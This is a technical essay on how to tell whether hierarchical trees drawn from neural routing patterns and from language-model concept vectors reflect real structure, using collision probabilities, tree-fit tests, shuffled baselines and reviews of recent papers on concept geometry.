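A tree that starts with component 1 groups 3 with 8 and 1 with 7, while a tree that starts with component 2 groups 3 with 1 and 8 with 7. Both trees represent the same attention patterns exactly, and five components can go in 120 orders.

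One could reply, with some justification, that the order isn't arbitrary, because Neurocoder ranks its components by singular value. If the singular values are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 and the output directions have equal length, switching component 1 from A to B changes the program five times as much as switching component 5.

But that is a reason to weight the components differently, not to read them in sequence. Suppose the singular values are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the output directions are orthonormal, and everything else is equal. If two digits' strings differ only in component 1, their programs differ by 5 times the length of $u_A - u_B$. If two other digits' strings differ in every component except 1, their programs differ by $\sqrt{4^2 + 3^2 + 2^2 + 1^2} \approx 5.5$ times that length. The tree's top split separates the first pair and keeps the second together, although the second pair's programs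 are less similar. Reading the components in order would be safe if each singular value exceeded the sum of all the later ones, as in 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, but Neurocoder's formula doesn't require this.

The ranking also says little about the digits, because it comes only from the reading order.

### Collisions that chance would produce

Three two-way choices give only eight strings, so ten digits can't each have their own. Even if 0 and 9 shared a leaf with no other digit in the 2020 tree, the other eight digits would have only seven leaves left, so at least two of them would also have to share one.

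The 2022 tree has 32 possible strings. If each digit got a random one, the probability that all ten would differ is

$$\frac{32 \times 31 \times \cdots \times 23}{32^{10}} \approx 0.21$$

so at least two digits would share a string about 79% of the time. The most likely outcome, with a probability of about 41%, is that exactly two digits share a string and the other eight each have their own.

A particular pair, such as 0 and 9, has only a 1 in 32 chance of sharing, so the collision would be informative if somebody had predicted it from how the digits look. But 4 and 9 would have been a more natural guess.

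Adding more components would probably separate 0 and 9 regardless of what the components did. With ten random two-way choices, all ten digits get different strings about 96% of the time. Random strings also often isolate a digit early. Some digit is alone on its branch 2% of the time after one choice and 62% of the time after two. So the early separation of 7 needs no special explanation unless it happens at the first branch.

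### One string for thousands of images

The tree gives each digit a single string, but the controller computes attention separately for each image. Le and Venkatesh do not report how many images of a digit follow its path.

Suppose each of the five components has its usual pattern in 90% of images of a 3, independently of the others. Then all five have their usual patterns in only $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$ of those images. If the figure is 80%, only 33% of the images follow the whole path.

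A typical string might not match any image. If three images of a 4 have the strings BBA, BAB and ABB, the most common letter in every position is B, so the typical string is BBB, which none of the images has.

### Testing whether distances fit a tree

People often draw trees from routing patterns by hierarchical clustering, which starts with a table of distances between items. It merges the two closest items into a group, then keeps merging the closest groups until only one is left. In one version, average linkage, the distance between two groups is the average distance between their members. The procedure returns a tree for any table, including a table of random numbers.

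A simple distance between two routing strings is the number of components in which they differ. The table below compares the two-letter strings from the earlier example with four-letter strings: AABA for 3, AAAA for 8, BBAB for 1 and BBAA for 7.

| Pair | Distance, two-letter strings | Distance, four-letter strings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 and 7 | 2 | 3 |
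| 8 and 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 and 7 | 1 | 2 |

Average linkage can group 3 with 8 and 1 with 7 in both sets. It then joins the two groups at a height equal to the average of the four distances between them, which is 3 for the four-letter strings and 1.5 for the two-letter strings. But four pairs of two-letter strings tie at a distance of 1, so the software could just as well have merged 3 with 1 and 8 with 7.

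The cophenetic correlation measures how well a tree preserves the distances it came from. For each pair of items, one notes the height at which the tree first joins them, and then correlates these heights with the original distances. The two-letter strings give

$$\frac{\sum (d - \bar d)(t - \bar t)}{\sqrt{\sum (d - \bar d)^2 \sum (t - \bar t)^2}} = \frac{1/3}{\sqrt{4/3 \times 1/3}} = 0.5$$

where $d$ is the distance between two digits, $t$ is the height at which the tree joins them, and $\bar d$ and $\bar t$ are the averages. For the four-letter strings, the correlation is 0.85.

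The four-point condition tests the distances directly, without building a tree first. One divides four items into two pairs, which is possible in three ways, and adds up the distances within the pairs:

| Pairs | Sum, two-letter strings | Sum, four-letter strings |
|---|---|---|
| 3–8 and 1–7 | 2 | 2 |
| 3–1 and 8–7 | 2 | 6 |
| 3–7 and 8–1 | 4 | 6 |

Four items can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives a sum of two distances. Distances fit a tree exactly if and only if the two largest of these sums are equal for every set of four items. Suppose a tree has items 3 and 8 on one side of a middle branch and items 1 and 7 on the other. The paths from 3 to 1 and from 8 to 7 together cover each outer branch once and the middle branch twice. The paths from 3 to 7 and from 8 to 1 do the same, so the two sums are equal. The four-letter strings meet this condition, but the two-letter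 strings don't.

The distances between the four-letter strings fit a tree exactly, but their cophenetic correlation is below 1 because average linkage puts all the digits at the same depth. An exact tree needs longer branches for 3 and 1, each of which has a component that sets it apart from the other digits.

Real distances rarely meet the condition exactly, so it helps to measure how far off they are. One measure is the gap between the two largest sums divided by the gap between the largest and the smallest. It is 0 for the four-letter strings and 1, the worst possible score, for the two-letter strings. Ten digits contain 210 sets of four, and averaging over these sets gives a score for the whole table. However, distances that are all equal also meet the condition. They fit a star, in which every digit has its own branch from the centre and no two digits are grouped together.

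Both measures need a baseline, because random strings also partly agree with a tree. Shuffling each component's letters among the digits keeps the number of As and Bs but breaks any link between components. If the real strings score no better than most of the shuffled ones, there is little reason to draw a tree.

### New images and new seeds

A tree that fits one table well might still depend on a few unusual images. One can check this by drawing a new set of images at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and rebuilding the tree, perhaps 1,000 times. If 3 and 8 form a pair in 950 of the trees, the pair does not depend on a few images. But all 1,000 trees describe the same trained network, so this check does not test whether the pair would appear if the network were trained again.

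Testing whether the grouping comes from the task rather than from one training run requires retraining the network from new random seeds. Trees are easier to compare across runs than slots because the comparison doesn't depend on which slot does what. If merges happened at random, 3 and 8 would end up as a pair in about 7% of trees, and the chance of this happening in at least three of ten runs would be about 3%. But there are 45 possible pairs, so one or two would probably reach three runs by luck. The pair to test should therefore be chosen before anyone looks at the trees.

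Rossigneux and Haroun made a related comparison when they found partly nested groupings in separately trained networks with four and eight modules.

A grouping that appears with every seed could still come from the images alone, since 3s and 8s look alike. Building a second tree from the images, after the same random projection that the classifier uses, would test for this. If both trees have the same groups, the routing tree may show only that similar images get similar attention.

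### Networks that really branch

Some networks do compute along a tree. In a hierarchical mixture of experts with two levels, the output is

$$y = \sum_i g_i(x) \sum_j g_{j|i}(x)\, E_{ij}(x)$$

A top gate gives branch $i$ the weight $g_i$, and a separate gate inside that branch gives expert $E_{ij}$ the weight $g_{j|i}$. If the left branch has a weight of 0.8 and its gate divides this evenly between two experts, each expert gets 0.4. Setting the left branch's weight to zero removes both experts. The two levels can't change places, because each branch has its own lower gate.

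An adaptive neural tree grows its branches during training. At each leaf, the training procedure tries adding a split or another layer, and keeps the change only if it improves predictions on held-out data. Small networks on the branches transform the image's representation, so a lower router's input depends on the path above it.

A neural-backed decision tree starts with a trained image classifier, whose last layer has one weight vector for each class. Hierarchical clustering turns these vectors into a tree, and each inner node gets the average of the vectors below it. The classifier then compares an image's features with the vectors at each node to choose a branch, or to assign probabilities to the branches. Clustering produces a tree from any set of vectors, but this network uses the tree to classify the image. Only the last stage branches, since all images pass through the same earlier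 layers.

An intervention can distinguish these networks from Neurocoder. If an experimenter forces an image down the other branch at the top of a branching network, different gates or routers then handle it. In single-step Neurocoder, switching component 1 from A to B leaves the attention for all the other components unchanged. Multi-step Neurocoder isn't a tree either, because its later queries don't depend on what it retrieved earlier.

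Even real branches need testing before anyone names them. A node that sends images of animals one way and vehicles the other might be responding to the grass and roads in the background.

### The dispute over concept hierarchies in language models

Researchers studying language models can start from a hierarchy people already agree on, such as organism, animal, bird. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) looked for such hierarchies in the vectors a model uses to score possible next words.

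They give each concept a vector $\ell$. The vector for "animal" should have the same dot product with every animal word and a dot product of zero with all other words. Moving the model's internal state along this vector should make animal words more likely without favouring birds over mammals. From requirements like these, they prove that

$$\ell_{animal} \cdot (\ell_{mammal} - \ell_{animal}) = 0$$

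What distinguishes mammals from other animals is therefore at a right angle to what all animals share.

They tested this on the language model Gemma-2B with 593 noun concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. They first whitened the word vectors to make their spread equal in all directions. The cosines between parent vectors and child-minus-parent vectors were close to zero, as the theorem predicts.

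But the right angles also appeared when Park and colleagues shuffled the vectors among the words, which destroys their meaning. A small example shows why. Suppose the vocabulary has six words with orthonormal vectors, a parent concept covers the first three words, and a child concept covers only the first. The definition then makes each concept's vector the average of its words' vectors:

$$\ell_{parent} = \left(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13, 0, 0, 0\right), \qquad \ell_{child} = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)$$

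The dot product of the two vectors and the squared length of $\ell_{parent}$ are both 1/3, so their difference is zero. The difference is zero for any grouping in which the child's words are a subset of the parent's, even if the groups are meaningless.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, by Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, argues on similar grounds that the pattern is trivial. Using the same code, Golechha and colleagues found right angles for five nonsense categories filled with unrelated objects, and again after replacing the model's trained word vectors with random ones. The random vectors also reproduced the finding that the vectors of sibling concepts form the corners of a simple geometric shape. Random vectors are nearly orthogonal in high dimensions anyway. In Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two of them typically differs from zero by about $1/\sqrt{2048}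 \approx 0.02$.

(Golechha and colleagues give a version of the six-word example in which the parent's vector is the sum of its words' vectors. The result would then be $1 - 3 = -2$, not zero. Their argument works once the vectors are averages.)

They also found joy at a right angle to sadness, although they had expected opposites to point in opposite directions. The definition requires the joy vector to have a dot product of zero with words for sadness, so this result is more an objection to the definition than a failed prediction.

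In one of their two controls, Park and colleagues replaced each concept's parent with a random concept, and the cosine moved far from zero. This control is weak. If $a$ and $b$ are unrelated vectors of equal length, the cosine between $a - b$ and $b$ is about −0.71 because $b$ appears in both. The control therefore shows that a concept overlaps with its real parent, which their shared words already guarantee.

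The other control is much better. It estimates each concept's vector from a separate random 70% of its words, so the child's words are no longer a subset of the parent's. The trained vectors stayed at right angles, but the shuffled ones gave cosines of around −0.2. This is close to the expected cosine of −0.24 for orthonormal word vectors when the child has half as many words as the parent. The trained vectors avoid this shift because words for the same concept have something in common, so different samples give nearly the same concept vector.

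Other parts of the pattern also disappeared after shuffling. Sibling concepts such as mammal and bird no longer had similar vectors, as they do in the trained model, and a concept's vector no longer picked out words that Park and colleagues left out when they estimated it. Right angles alone are therefore poor evidence of a hierarchy, but the word vectors do contain information about one.

### A hierarchy from word counts

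The model may not need any special mechanism for hierarchies. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, start from the observation that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. They model this association, for two words separated by $d$ steps in the hierarchy, as

$$f(d) = 1.967\, e^{-1.235\, d}$$

They put these values into a table with a row and a column for every word. Each eigenvector of the table gives every word a coordinate, and the eigenvalues rank the eigenvectors by importance. Nava and Wyart prove that for a regular tree, the leading eigenvector gives all words the same sign. Among the eigenvectors that separate branches, the most important makes the broadest split, and less important ones make finer splits.

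For the words organism, plant, animal, flower, tree, bird and fish, the largest eigenvalue is about 3.5. The eigenvector that separates plants from animals has an eigenvalue of 2.7. The eigenvectors that separate flower from tree and bird from fish both have an eigenvalue of 1.8, so software may return any mixture of the two.

Nava and Wyart found this organization in simple word embeddings built from co-occurrence counts and in Gemma's word vectors. In both, the leading directions matched the predictions much better than they did when the words were shuffled. Their model also reproduces the near-right angles between parents and children that Park and colleagues found. They conclude that the hierarchy is real but comes from word statistics, and that it may be useful to the model without having developed for that purpose.

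In this case, ranking directions by importance does recover a coarse-to-fine tree. But the eigenvalues come from the finished table of associations rather than from a reading order. The hierarchy was also known in advance, and the comparison with shuffled words could have failed. Nobody has compared Neurocoder's digit tree with a known hierarchy or with shuffled strings.

### Editing one branch

The geometry of word vectors does not show whether a model uses a hierarchy to answer questions. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* tests for such use by changing one link in the hierarchy and checking the levels above it. For example, the researchers edited the model's internal state for the city of Tiberias to change its country from Israel to Morocco. The model then also preferred Northern Africa to Western Asia as the city's region, and Africa to Asia as its continent.

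After edits of this kind, Llama 3.1 8B preferred the new country 30% of the time, the new region 56% and the new continent 63%. The continent therefore changed without the country in at least 33% of cases, which does not fit a model that works out the continent from the country one step at a time. When the old and new countries were in the same region, the model kept the right region and continent 85% of the time, so the edits did not simply scramble its answers. The researchers describe the effects as consistent with a hierarchy overall but do not claim to have rewritten a complete tree inside the model.
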